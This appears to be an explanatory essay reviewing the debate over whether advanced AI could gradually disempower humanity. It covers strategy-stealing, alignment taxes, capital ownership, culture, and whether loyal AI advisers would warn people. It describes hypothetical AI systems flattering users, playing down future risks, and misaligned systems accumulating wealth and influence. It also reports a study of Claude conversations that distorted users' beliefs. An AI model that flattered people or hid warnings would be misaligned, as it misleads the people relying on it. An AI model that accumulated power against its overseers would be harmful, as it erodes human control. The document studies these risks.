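Kulveit thinks this picture of large organizations is mistaken, because the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it. For example, if a chief executive decided that the company should earn less and employ more people, the board might soon replace them with someone who served the company better. Krueger likewise argues that bureaucracies and automated decision systems already gain power at people's expense.

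This reply is stronger when no one can override the institution. A founder who holds most of a company's votes can change its purpose or close it, but a shareholder with 1% of the votes can't, and no single official in a democracy has that kind of power over the state. Kulveit's account therefore fits republics and widely held companies much better than dictatorships and founder-controlled companies. To explain how all humans lose power, it would also have to cover dictators and controlling founders.

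AI could also weaken an institution's ability to constrain its leader. Kulveit and colleagues list greater control as one reason for governments to adopt it. Human officials form their own power bases and challenge authority out of conviction, but AI officials won't if people successfully control them. A president whose orders such systems always obey has less to fear from the civil service than earlier presidents did. Kulveit himself expects AI aligned to a president to lead towards personal dictatorship in this way, which supports the critics.

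Total disempowerment requires that the systems obey the institution and that no person can change this. A country might reach that point by trying to prevent a dictatorship. Suppose its parliament fears that a president will capture the government's AI, so it requires a dozen bodies to agree before anyone can alter the system's goals. If those bodies can never agree, the president can't misuse the system, but nobody can correct it either. This gives Kulveit's claim a more definite mechanism, though it works only if people leave the rule in place after they see where it leads.

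### The example of the kings

Kulveit's main illustration of formal power without real power is the British monarchy. Kulveit traces Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, back to customs collectors in about the 13th century. Kings then had a large say in setting these taxes and could use the money, whereas the present king has very little say. Kulveit suggests that an AI economy might similarly collect income in the name of humans who have almost no influence over how it is used.

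A commenter replied that kings lost their powers through open conflict rather than a subtle process. Charles I was executed after he fought Parliament. When James II defied it, he lost his throne to a king who accepted tighter limits. American colonists won their independence in a war, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. After that, British kings had good reason to give up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the others surrendering, which resembles a conventional AI takeover much more than gradual disempowerment.

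The history of taxation also supports this reply. *Charles I*, a historical essay, traces the limits on royal taxation to the civil war under King John and to Magna Carta, which removed the king's ability to tax by decree. So rebels were already restricting the king's control over revenue in the century when Kulveit's example begins.

But violence doesn't explain the whole decline. No British monarch since 1708 has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament, though the formal power to do so remains. Another commenter pointed out that medieval kings depended on nobles, who needed a royal court to settle their disputes. As kings gathered absolute power, they undermined the nobles' reason for having a king.

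The commenter who raised the revolts also saw a role for persuasion. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some aristocrats who read them came to sincerely believe that ordinary people should have more power. AI that produced most of a society's culture might similarly persuade humans to give up power. But the commenter doubted that this would work, arguing that the court of Louis XVI tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions only because it had no equally witty writer on its own side. If AI makes such talent cheap, groups that favour human control could fund just 1% of the content and still make it about as engaging as the rest.

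Duvenaud gave Wiblin a better example, the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on a giant new source of wealth, and their share of influence shrank without their losing a war.

In all these cases, the power went to other people, such as members of Parliament and factory owners. The examples are good evidence that people can keep a title or an estate after losing the influence that once came with it. But they can't show that humans would lose power altogether, because kings and aristocrats had only human rivals.

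If revolts helped bring down kings, they might also stop people from losing power to AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for showing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes the slide worse but none that slows it. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has already done, so major conflict could begin before AI is powerful enough to replace them.

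It is fair to object that the scenario unfolds too smoothly, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt. They argue that governments could use AI to predict unrest and suppress it before it put real pressure on them. An uprising is therefore most likely to succeed while a government still needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Would a tiny ruling group last?

Greenblatt thinks the people who keep control could cheaply keep everyone else alive. Feeding all humans costs around 1% of world output, according to one estimate in the discussion, and this share would fall as AI made the economy larger. Another commenter objected that feeding people is a low standard. Keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take nearly all of today's output, although this share would also fall as the economy grew.

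The same commenter asked whether the arrangement would be stable. If one person ruled with the help of aligned AI, it probably would be, barring a revolution or a change in the ruler's values. With several rulers it might be less stable, because a country that spent heavily on its citizens could lose ground to one that spent everything on power, much as a company with human staff could lose to an automated one.

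Whether that pressure matters depends on how much a country spends on its citizens. One that spends a thousandth of its income on them is unlikely to lose for that reason alone, but one that spends a third might. Even a country ruthless enough to spend nothing on them would still have a ruler. The argument shows how competition could reduce the number of people in power, or make them treat everyone else worse, but not how the last few would lose control.

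One reply to Davidson suggested that rulers might choose to replace humanity even though they could easily afford to keep people alive. Some might prefer to simulate humanity's greatest moments, or to turn everyone into digital minds to save money. Davidson answered that the writer might be underestimating how cheap it would be to keep every living person alive and allow them up to eight children each, with stricter limits later. Rulers might still choose not to do this, even if it were cheap. But a ruler who chooses to replace the population is still exercising power, so this would count as total disempowerment only if the ruler also gave up control.

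If a small group did keep control, its stability could be bad for everyone else. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* warns that even after alignment is solved, AI could produce states that are more stable and more totalitarian than any before them. Opponents of past dictators could at least hope that the dictator would die or the army would change sides.

### Is rule by a handful an existential catastrophe?

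Part of the disagreement is about what "existential" means. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but lose their share of influence. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards the ends it chooses.

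When a handful of people rule, some humans can still decide how resources are used, so humanity's potential depends on what the rulers want and whether anyone can ever replace them. Humanity could recover from a ruler who kept everyone poor for ten years and then lost power, though the harm would be terrible. But a group that held power indefinitely and refused to let anyone else shape the future could cause a permanent loss without killing anyone.

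*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated influence alone is not enough to show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who claims it will has to explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. The same standard should apply to optimists who expect the powerful to be kind.

In the comments on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, one participant argued that AI would create so much wealth that even slightly altruistic rulers could prevent mass suffering with a tiny fraction of it. Others replied that people often abuse those who can't fight back and convince themselves that the victims deserve it. One of them pointed out that European Christians who had long opposed enslaving fellow Christians found justifications for slavery in the Americas once it became profitable.

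Another commenter cited Norway as a reason for hope, because it was already a rich democracy when it found oil and didn't become significantly more authoritarian. The commenter expected it to remain a democracy, with substantial redistribution, even if oil revenue rose to 95% of its economy. But Norway is a single case, oil makes up far less than 95% of its economy, and like other oil states it still needs human workers.

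Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), questioned whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad. He noted that aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and that people don't generally consider this bad. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who treats every loss of relative power as a disaster. But aristocrats who lost their privileges could still share in the rights that other citizens were gaining, whereas people who lost power to a permanent ruling group would have no such rights.

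For most people, it might make little difference whether power went to a few humans or to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes rule by a few humans as the political disempowerment of almost everyone, and ranks it among the world's most pressing problems. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* doesn't treat human rule as obviously better than AI rule. The difference may matter more for the distant future. Human rulers might share some of the values of the people they excluded, or eventually hand power back, though neither could be relied on.

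The critics' objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that no human would keep control than against the claim that the result could be catastrophic. Greenblatt himself says that the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring.

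## Can people with capital and loyal AI keep their share of power?

In the discussion under the paper, Greenblatt briefly argued that some humans could stay in control even though AI systems would think faster and never stop working. People own capital and have other kinds of influence, and loyal AI could look after each person's interests cheaply and well. People who save their income could then expect to keep about the same share of influence they started with, even if nobody cooperated. Those starting shares might be very unequal, and the argument gives no reason to expect them to even out.

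### The strategy-stealing assumption

Greenblatt relies on an idea from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence consists of resources that are useful for many purposes, such as money, computing power or political support, so people can collect them before they know what they want to do with them.

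The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some games, an extra move never hurts. If the second player in such a game had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then "steal" that strategy by copying it. They can't both win, so the second player can't have a sure way to win.

When applied to AI, the argument relies on symmetry. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, split into 99 equal portions. If loyal AI manages each portion as skilfully as the misaligned AI manages its own, the misaligned AI has no advantage over any of them, so on average it should still have about 1% at the end.

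Christiano discusses several ways this could fail. People care about much besides the distant future, so they might devote only a tenth of their resources to influencing it while the AI devoted all of its own. The AI's 1% share could then become about 10%. An AI that cared only about the future might also expand more ruthlessly, or accept losses in defending itself that people wouldn't. Christiano thinks this would give the AI a one-time advantage, and that a human majority might recover some of the loss, for example by taxing savers.

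Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's alignment proposals, replied that even a one-time loss could destroy much of the future's potential value, if people would have given the long run more weight after thinking about it properly. Christiano said he worried about people neglecting the long run. He also thought the essay should include another failure, in which people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it can happen even if researchers know how to align AI.

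Wei Dai also argued that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. A loyal AI that goes along with its owner's mistakes and short-sighted wishes will lose ground to a rival that has no such owner. Christiano answered that the owner can tell the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep that influence under the owner's control, instead of giving it narrow orders such as starting a car company.

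This answer makes the assumption more plausible, but it shows how much people would have to delegate. An owner who insists on understanding every decision isn't copying the strategy of a rival who doesn't. The strategy-stealing argument therefore can't reassure someone who thinks people keep power only while they take part in decisions. It is meant for someone who would be satisfied if people could still choose what to do with the proceeds at the end.

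### Who would receive the income?

Davidson gives an economic version of the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He asks why people's share of total income would fall if they lost their wages. If AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Suppose a delivery company pays 60% of its income to its drivers and 40% to its shareholders. If it replaces the drivers with machines that it owns, the shareholders receive everything left after running costs. The drivers are much worse off, but no money has gone to an AI.

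Davidson expects that even if the law let AI systems earn wages, those wages would fall to subsistence level, which for an AI is the cost of the computing power it runs on. If wages were higher, it would be profitable to build more hardware and run more copies until competition between the copies removed the surplus, leaving the systems nothing to save. If wages somehow stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

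A commenter objected that the point about subsistence would also imply that humans could never threaten monkeys by dominating the economy, since humans would reproduce until they too were at subsistence level. Davidson replied that the human economy produces nothing for monkeys, whereas an economy in which humans had all the spare money would produce what humans wanted.

The commenter then compared AI systems to companies. Competition pushes a company's revenue down towards its costs, but some companies still earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage from their size or network of customers. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence, though he expected them to come close. The comparison is a good one because a few AI systems could become extremely rich even if the average wage were near subsistence, but only if they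 were allowed to keep what they earned.

Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead people to give AIs property rights. An owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still own it, so giving the AI property rights wouldn't make the business more competitive. He thinks people might grant such rights out of sympathy for AIs they have come to know. He would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any AI-run company unless there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

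Taxing AI could also be harder than Davidson suggests. The same commenter expected it to resemble taxing corporations, because AI systems could form complicated legal organizations and blur the line between consumption and investment. For example, an AI-run company might build a data centre for the AI's own purposes and record it as a business expense. Davidson found this interesting and noted that it would be a problem even if AI earned no wages. People could own every share in the economy while a growing part of its output went to things they didn't want, so his income argument depends on AI being loyal as well as on humans owning the shares.

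Most people own too little capital to live on. Davidson suggests that the government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their incomes would then no longer depend on the government deciding each year to redistribute, though they would still depend on it respecting their accounts.

### A cost people pay once, or every year

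The share of power that people keep also depends on how much they lose by keeping their AI loyal. In his argument with Krueger over the two competing teams, Greenblatt asked whether the team that kept its humans in charge would go on losing relative power or lose some only once. He suspected that this was the crux of their disagreement, with Krueger expecting a perpetual alignment tax and Greenblatt himself thinking that a one-time tax "gets you somewhere".

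People with capital and loyal AI can lose even a very large share of resources if their resources grow more slowly than everyone else's. Suppose they start with 99% of all resources, and systems outside human control start with 1%. If the human side's growth rate is lower by *d* per year, the ratio of its resources to the other side's after *t* years is 99 × e^(−*dt*). The two sides are equal after (ln 99)/*d* years, or about 4.6/*d*. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast.

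| Cost to the human side | Result |
|---|---|
| Loses half its resources once | Keeps about 98% of the total |
| Loses nine-tenths once | Keeps about 91% |
| Loses 99% once | Keeps about half |
| Grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly | Falls to half after about 460 years |
| Grows 5 points a year more slowly | Falls to half after about 92 years |
| Grows 50 points a year more slowly | Falls to half after about 9 years |

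A large one-time loss does little damage to a side that starts with nearly everything, but that side eventually loses its lead if it always grows even slightly slower than the other. A gap of 50 percentage points between their growth rates is possible only if the economy grows far faster than it does today, which many people in this debate expect from advanced AI.

The gap could also shrink. If it started at 50 points and halved every year, the human side would lose about half of its relative position in total and still have a share of about 98%. Greenblatt's case can therefore hold even if alignment remains a disadvantage after the initial investment, as long as that disadvantage shrinks quickly enough.

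Greenblatt expects that once alignment is solved, loyal AI will be able to compete exactly as its rivals do. In that case, keeping AI loyal would be only a very small ongoing disadvantage. If people are in a great hurry, he expects them to hand much of the alignment work to an AI of doubtful trustworthiness. That AI might fail to align its successors, but he still regards this as a one-time loss.

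Krueger's point about the cost of checking suggests that owners could lose their share of power if they have to check each new generation of AI from scratch. If each check reduced the ratio of their share to their rivals' share by 5%, their share would fall from 99% to half after about 90 generations. At 20%, it would take about 21. A one-time tax on each generation becomes a perpetual tax if new generations keep coming, so Greenblatt's argument requires later checks to be much cheaper than the first.

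Greenblatt found it more plausible that people's or AI systems' values would drift unless somebody accepted a substantial alignment tax for a long time, though he didn't think the paper's story described this problem well. He and Krueger still agree about more than the argument over the two teams suggests, since neither thinks people could safely ignore a permanent alignment tax.

Another commenter tried to show that a permanent cost was unavoidable. In their example, one company spends $5,000 a month on a human and $5,000 on five AI workers, while a second spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. If each AI worker does as much as a person, the second company produces ten units of work for every six from the first, and investors will choose it. This is a good argument that people will lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that they will lose their capital, because the second company can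 have human shareholders.

Human shareholders have living expenses that an AI could avoid. If their investments return 20% a year and they spend a tenth of the return, their wealth grows about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than that of an AI that reinvests everything, and a 99% share would fall to 50% in about 230 years. But as people became richer, they could live well on an ever smaller fraction of their wealth, and the gap in growth rates would shrink toward zero. It would persist for people whose spending rose with their income.

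### Can owners keep up with a changing economy?

So far the calculation has assumed that capital simply grows. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a similar argument from another blog, No Set Gauge. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return, so someone with a hundred times as much money as a neighbour will always have a hundred times as much. The argument was a warning about permanent inequality between people, but it also supports Davidson's position, because an AI that invested for itself would do no better than a person with a good adviser.

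AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people won't keep their position by default, even if they own all the capital at the start and the transition is peaceful. Kulveit cited the essay in his reply to Davidson. The essay's main historical example is the landowning aristocracy, which Duvenaud also used when he spoke to Wiblin. Aristocrats became minor figures at best within 100 to 200 years, even though they had owned most of the capital when factories and railways needed enormous investment.

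Millidge attributes this partly to a change in what counted as capital. Land had been the safe and familiar investment, while factories were risky and often earned far more. Someone who started with one small factory could reinvest the profits and overtake a family that owned half a county. The most valuable capital in an AI economy might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet, and people who own today's assets could be slow to switch.

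Millidge thinks that owning a little of everything, the obvious way to keep one's share, is much harder than it sounds. A stock market index covers today's large companies, but most of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones, and nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley. A pension fund might own a small part of a venture capital fund, but middlemen take a cut at each step. The fastest-growing companies may also need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

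Davidson replied that he expects people to have AI that invests on their behalf, as venture capitalists do for their clients today, and that he wasn't thinking of index funds. He thinks the AI would have to be badly misaligned for this to fail. But laws can keep people from investing even when they have excellent advisers. Someone answering for Kulveit pointed out in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection laws and of rules that discouraged companies from listing their shares. Ordinary people can buy shares once a company lists them, but early investors may have taken much of the gain by then.

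Another participant objected that these laws would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The person answering for Kulveit agreed about most systems, but thought the few inside a successful new company could copy themselves and multiply their advantage very quickly. The objector still didn't see why those systems would grow faster than people with the same access and help from AI. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest. That seems right, since the restrictions explain how most people could fall behind but not how AI would overtake everyone.

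Millidge tries to explain that last step with an argument about "leakage". A medieval landlord knew roughly what each field would produce, so he could set the rent high enough to take nearly all the surplus. The owner of a site for a new factory couldn't, because only the industrialist knew what the factory might earn. If people owned all the computers and rented them to independent AI agents for $100 an hour, some agents might earn $105 an hour and others $180. The owners couldn't tell which were which, so the agents earning $180 would keep $80 an hour and could begin to invest it.

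When owners lose some of their wealth to newcomers, the loss compounds. Millidge supposes that 1% goes to newcomers in each "round" of economic growth, which would leave the original owners with half of the total after about 69 rounds. But he thinks that existing owners today probably capture less than half of the value that growth creates. If they lost half of everything in each round, they would have about 3% after five. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so a boom could make the owners richer while shrinking their share more quickly.

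This calculation is probably too severe, because it treats all wealth as at risk in every round. If the owners kept what they already had and lost only half of the new wealth, while the economy doubled each round, they would still have about 24% after five rounds. But even this smaller loss recurs every round, so Greenblatt's one-time loss can't represent it.

The more important assumption is that the newcomers are independent AI agents. In the past, the wealth some people lost went to other people. If every AI agent that rents a computer belongs to a person, the $80 an hour goes to that person, and humanity's share doesn't change. Millidge says there is little direct economic incentive to build independent agents instead of ones strictly aligned with human wishes, but he worries about mistakes, hostile people and a slow drift towards autonomy. One commenter thought the commercial incentive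 was stronger, because an employee who can pursue long-term goals is more valuable than one who can't. But an AI can pursue long-term goals for its owner without owning anything itself.

Another commenter used the aristocracy to make the same point. If aristocrats had owned a certain share of the capital in 1750, and the same share of all industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted to making them richer, the aristocrats would probably have kept their position. This is the best reply to the historical example, because the real aristocrats owned land but the people with the new skills worked for themselves.

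Commenters also disagreed about what happened to the aristocrats. One said that the heirs of European nobility were still very rich on average, and another answered that this counted only the families that had survived wars, revolutions and land reform. Neither gave figures for the typical noble family. Duvenaud believes the English aristocracy became slightly poorer even in absolute terms, while Millidge thinks many of their descendants live better than they would have without industrialization. A family can become richer and still lose power, and Millidge expects this to happen to humanity, with people enjoying great abundance while their share of the economy falls towards zero over decades or centuries.

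His last reason is that owners often have little control over what they own. Managers know much more about a company than its shareholders do, and someone who owns a small part of a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would make this worse by working faster than any human could follow. One of the paper's authors told Roger that he had very little sense of what the companies whose shares he owned were doing. Roger agreed but replied that companies still mostly serve their shareholders, which is why shares are such a good investment, and that shareholders could spend the proceeds on art if they wanted to.

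Roger is right that owners don't need to understand a company to profit from it. But courts, auditors and takeover bids help keep managers honest, and each relies on somebody being able to tell when a company is cheating. Loyal AI could detect cheating for the owners. If AI isn't loyal, the owners might own everything on paper and have no way to find out what they had lost.

### Who would enforce the owners' rights?

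Shares and savings have value only if other people, or machines, respect the owner's claim to them. Kulveit argued that people in Britain and the United States often see property rights as very stable, although these rights depend on the state to enforce them. People who lived entirely on capital income or tax-funded payments would depend more on the state continuing to enforce those rights.

Davidson asked why this would be new, since property already depends completely on the state. The person answering for Kulveit replied that wages limit the damage. A worker who loses all her savings can earn more next month, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This explains why losing property would be worse for people without wages. Whether it would also be more likely depends on the authors' earlier claim that a state has less reason to look after people whose work it no longer needs.

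Duvenaud described how the failure might happen. For a long time, people might live in luxury while the machine economy grew around them, with little pressure to take anything from them. After the economy had doubled enough times, a basic resource such as land or energy would become scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then look "criminally decadent", because the same acre could support millions of digital minds that the government found more deserving. By then the economy might be hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, and its legal owners would not produce anything or make its decisions.

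He admitted that this was one of the vaguer parts of the story and that he had no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small rent forever. He accepted that property rights might survive and that keeping humans alive would be very cheap. But the scenario includes a risk that growth rates leave out. A government can confiscate everything in a day, whereas an owner who falls behind by 5 points a year has decades to react.

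Strategy-stealing can preserve people's share of power only if it covers politics and force as well as investment. People's loyal AI would have to lobby, campaign and guard against attack as effectively as any rival's. Greenblatt sets similar conditions. He thinks none of the objections to strategy-stealing is existential once everyone has vastly superintelligent, aligned representatives and is physically safe from weapons such as engineered diseases. His argument is convincing for a world that meets those conditions, but many people could lose their property before then, and those who lost everything would have no share left to preserve.

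### Do people with money control culture?

Owners could also keep their capital but change their minds about how to use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce most of what people read, watch and listen to, which could gradually make people more willing to give up power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson grants that AI will dominate the supply of culture but says that people with money will dominate demand. He expects people's strong survival instincts to keep them from paying for culture that promotes their deaths. He says human demand would also influence the culture that AI systems produced for one another, because people would prefer to deal with systems that had good effects on their lives.

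Davidson also expects people to learn from one another's mistakes. He thinks people who let AI exploit their psychological weaknesses will visibly do badly and lose status and money, while others, including later generations, will copy those who do well by choosing culture that helps them flourish. He doesn't regard this argument as conclusive.

Kulveit thinks this relies too much on economics, which usually takes people's preferences as given. Culture forms those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture can shape what consumers want to buy. He said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan often influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter, and even the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Kulveit argued that if wealth protected people from ideas that were bad for them, it should have protected Musk,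 the richest person in the world.

Davidson found the example interesting but noted that people would own and control the AI that produced culture, whereas Musk doesn't own the people running these accounts. He also argued that ideas bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence, so there was still some selection against them. For example, an idea that left him addicted to his phone wouldn't spread by making him more successful.

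Human ownership is weaker protection here than Davidson suggests. The person answering for Kulveit asked why people already produce clickbait. They do it because it pays, and a company whose shareholders want profit will have its AI produce whatever holds attention best. The AI would be obeying its owners while making the culture around them worse. Each shareholder might dislike the result but be unable to change it by selling a few shares.

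One of the paper's authors accepted that culture and the economy are closely linked but saw no reason this link would keep both healthy. The author worried less about people going without a basic income than about the idea of handing power to AI as quickly as possible winning out. Another reply compared the arrival of AI to mass immigration, which can change a culture before an older generation dies. People would spend more and more of their time with AI systems that outnumbered them.

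Davidson agreed that culture could shift in favour of handing over power even if people kept their money. He thought ordinary competition would be enough to cause this, and that the danger would then be handing power to misaligned AI. But his argument about visible failure applies only to ideas that harm the person who holds them. A belief that humans should leave the future to AI could make someone rich, cheerful and widely admired, which would give other people reason to copy it.

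## Would aligned AI warn people and help them coordinate?

An idea that leads people to give up their power can spread more easily if nobody warns them of that result. The critics expect loyal AI to warn them. In the discussion under the paper, Greenblatt argued that once AI reliably does what individuals want, people will ask it what would follow from different ways of running companies and governments, and will choose something else if the answer is that every human would lose power.

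Greenblatt noted that alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy and Christiano had made similar arguments in reply to an earlier post, which made a claim like the paper's. Kosoy thought the AI systems in that post's stories went wrong because they weren't aligned with their own users. Christiano suggested that if companies really served their shareholders, the people running them would recognize when things were going badly for humans in the long term and coordinate to prevent it. One of the paper's authors objected that Kosoy was answering a slightly different claim, since the paper is about AI that serves institutions. Greenblatt still thought her reply was directly relevant.

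Duvenaud called the objection a good one and accepted that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. He still worried about races in which every competitor ends up worse off but whoever stops first loses.

A warning prevents disempowerment only if people ask for advice, the AI foresees the danger and tells them, they believe it, they have some way to act, and enough other people act too. Greenblatt said that problems requiring coordination might be an exception to his argument.

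### Will people ask?

Greenblatt finds it hard to imagine a world in which alignment is solved but people never ask what is happening, or have no AI that would try to answer well. He accepts that organizations might delude many people, including by denying them access to AI advisers or tampering with the advice. But he doesn't believe very powerful people would let their own organizations delude them before they had asked anyone what was happening.

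Greenblatt had written that "we" would ask AI systems, and Kulveit asked who "we" meant. A cabinet, a board of directors and an unemployed driver would ask different systems different questions, and the answers might never reach the same people. Greenblatt's argument is much stronger for the directors than for the driver, and he mainly used it to show that some humans would keep power.

Krueger thinks asking AI for advice instead of letting it decide would be hopelessly uncompetitive. He thinks that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, waiting hours or weeks for people to reach a thoughtful decision would be "organizational suicide." He also expects that leaders who reject an arrangement because it would disempower humans will lose their positions to leaders who accept it.

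Greenblatt, who is happy for loyal and very capable AI to make every decision, replied that he only meant people would ask at some point. This addresses the complaint about speed, because a board whose AI sets prices every minute could still spend a week each year considering whether its members will keep control. It doesn't address Krueger's prediction about leaders who act on an unwelcome answer.

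Byrnes raised a different problem, which he calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". If people lack wisdom, he argued, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't supply it. For example, if a minister would rather not know that a policy is failing and asks how to defend it in parliament, a loyal AI will write a good speech defending it.

Byrnes gave the example of American officials early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when rules hindered testing for the virus. He imagined half of the officials asking an AI whether there was a way to allow testing, and the other half asking how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment. He thinks testing might well have remained illegal, even if the AI had given every official the help they wanted.

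The law is too strong if it means that AI can never make people wiser. Some foolish choices come from ignorance, and people who want to avoid a disaster will choose better once they know one is coming. The law applies best to people who have a reason not to find out, such as those whose salary, status or political faction depends on handing more work to AI, and these may be the people whose questions matter most.

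### Will the AI foresee the danger and say so?

One commenter summarized the optimists' position as saying that if a loyal AI with general human-level ability can't notice that society is drifting towards disempowerment, people can't either, so there is little point in their working on the problem. Kulveit and colleagues have already described the danger in print, so an AI adviser wouldn't have to discover it.

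Predicting the effect of a particular decision is harder. A ministry that asks an AI whether to automate one tax office may correctly learn that the office will work faster and make fewer mistakes. Any harm would come from thousands of such decisions combined, and the AI could answer each question truthfully without warning anyone. Someone would also have to ask about the combined effect, and the ministry may have nobody responsible for doing so.

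In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson allows that even superintelligent AI might be unable to tell where the process leads. He later added that he finds it more plausible that AI advisers would give too little warning of a future that falls far short of what was possible than of one in which everybody dies. So the objection gives more reason to expect that people will avoid extinction than that they will avoid a comfortable loss of influence.

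An AI that foresees the danger might also fail to mention it. In his story about companies that sell flattery, Davidson concedes that markets may not supply honest advice, because people dislike hearing some truths that would serve their long-term interests. In his companion story about partly misaligned AI, the systems become more accurate where people can check them but still play down future risks. This would make the problem harder to spot, because people who saw that an AI was right about tax law and medicine would also trust it about the future of humanity, without good reason.

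Developers also have their own interests. One commenter doubted that Anthropic's AI, Claude, would tell the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pause AI development, even if pausing were the right decision.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) provides some evidence about how people respond to flattering advice. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud also helped write the gradual disempowerment paper. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or have them act against their values. On a set of conversations that people had also labelled, more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

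About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development. When the AI risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was usually by agreeing too readily with what the person already thought, and seldom by inventing facts.

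The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. People therefore marked the AI down for harm they noticed but approved of conversations that misled them without their knowledge.

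Davidson's story depends on this pattern. A company that trained its AI to win approval could reward it for leaving out an unwelcome warning. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores responses during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference. They used it to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses to each prompt, which did not substantially change the rate of disempowering responses. Anthropic's researchers had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It was less biased towards disempowering responses than the raw ratings might suggest, but it did little to protect users from them.

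People who choose to rate a conversation may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker answer. The problem also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Most of the troubling cases concerned partners, health and personal beliefs, so the figures can't show what AI would tell a head of government about the future of the state. They suggest that user approval is a poor way to keep advice honest, but also that most people who want honest advice can get it, since severe cases are very rare.

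### Will people believe the warning?

Duvenaud expects AI to remain the most trustworthy source of information for almost everybody, even though people will hear about its biases and sometimes notice them. He compares it to Wikipedia, which he considers obviously biased on many politicized topics but still usually the best source for anyone who doesn't know an expert. If he is right, people will take an AI's warnings seriously, which supports the critics' argument. But they will also have little reason to look further if the AI doesn't warn them.

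Leaders already have access to experts and often ignore them. One reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* granted that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to avoid coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers. AI will solve this problem if good advisers are hard to find, but not if leaders prefer people who praise them and never become rivals. An AI that the leader can adjust may be easier to turn into a flatterer than a person would be.

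Roger doubted that AI-made media could fool everyone about the state of the world. He asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. Even if the media had persuaded a tenth of the population to prefer the statues, the rest could see what had happened to that tenth. This is a strong objection to scenarios that end in visible mass poverty under an elected government. It is weaker when people are comfortable, because a politician would find it harder to show voters that they have less influence over the economy than they did ten years ago.

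### Can people act on the advice?

Kulveit imagined someone asking a helpful, honest and harmless AI whether they were being disempowered. The AI says that they are, and that avoiding it would require massive government reform. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilize the government, because doing so would break the law and AI overseers loyal to the government are watching, so it offers mental health advice instead.

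The joke reflects a real conflict between two safety goals. Developers want AI to obey the law and work under close monitoring, partly because they fear misaligned systems, but whoever runs the monitoring can also decide which reforms a citizen may plan. Still, much reform is legal, and an AI that refuses to help with a coup can help someone run for office, organize a petition or sue a ministry. Kulveit's scenario is most worrying where a government has already outlawed effective opposition, or can do so once every adviser must obey its laws.

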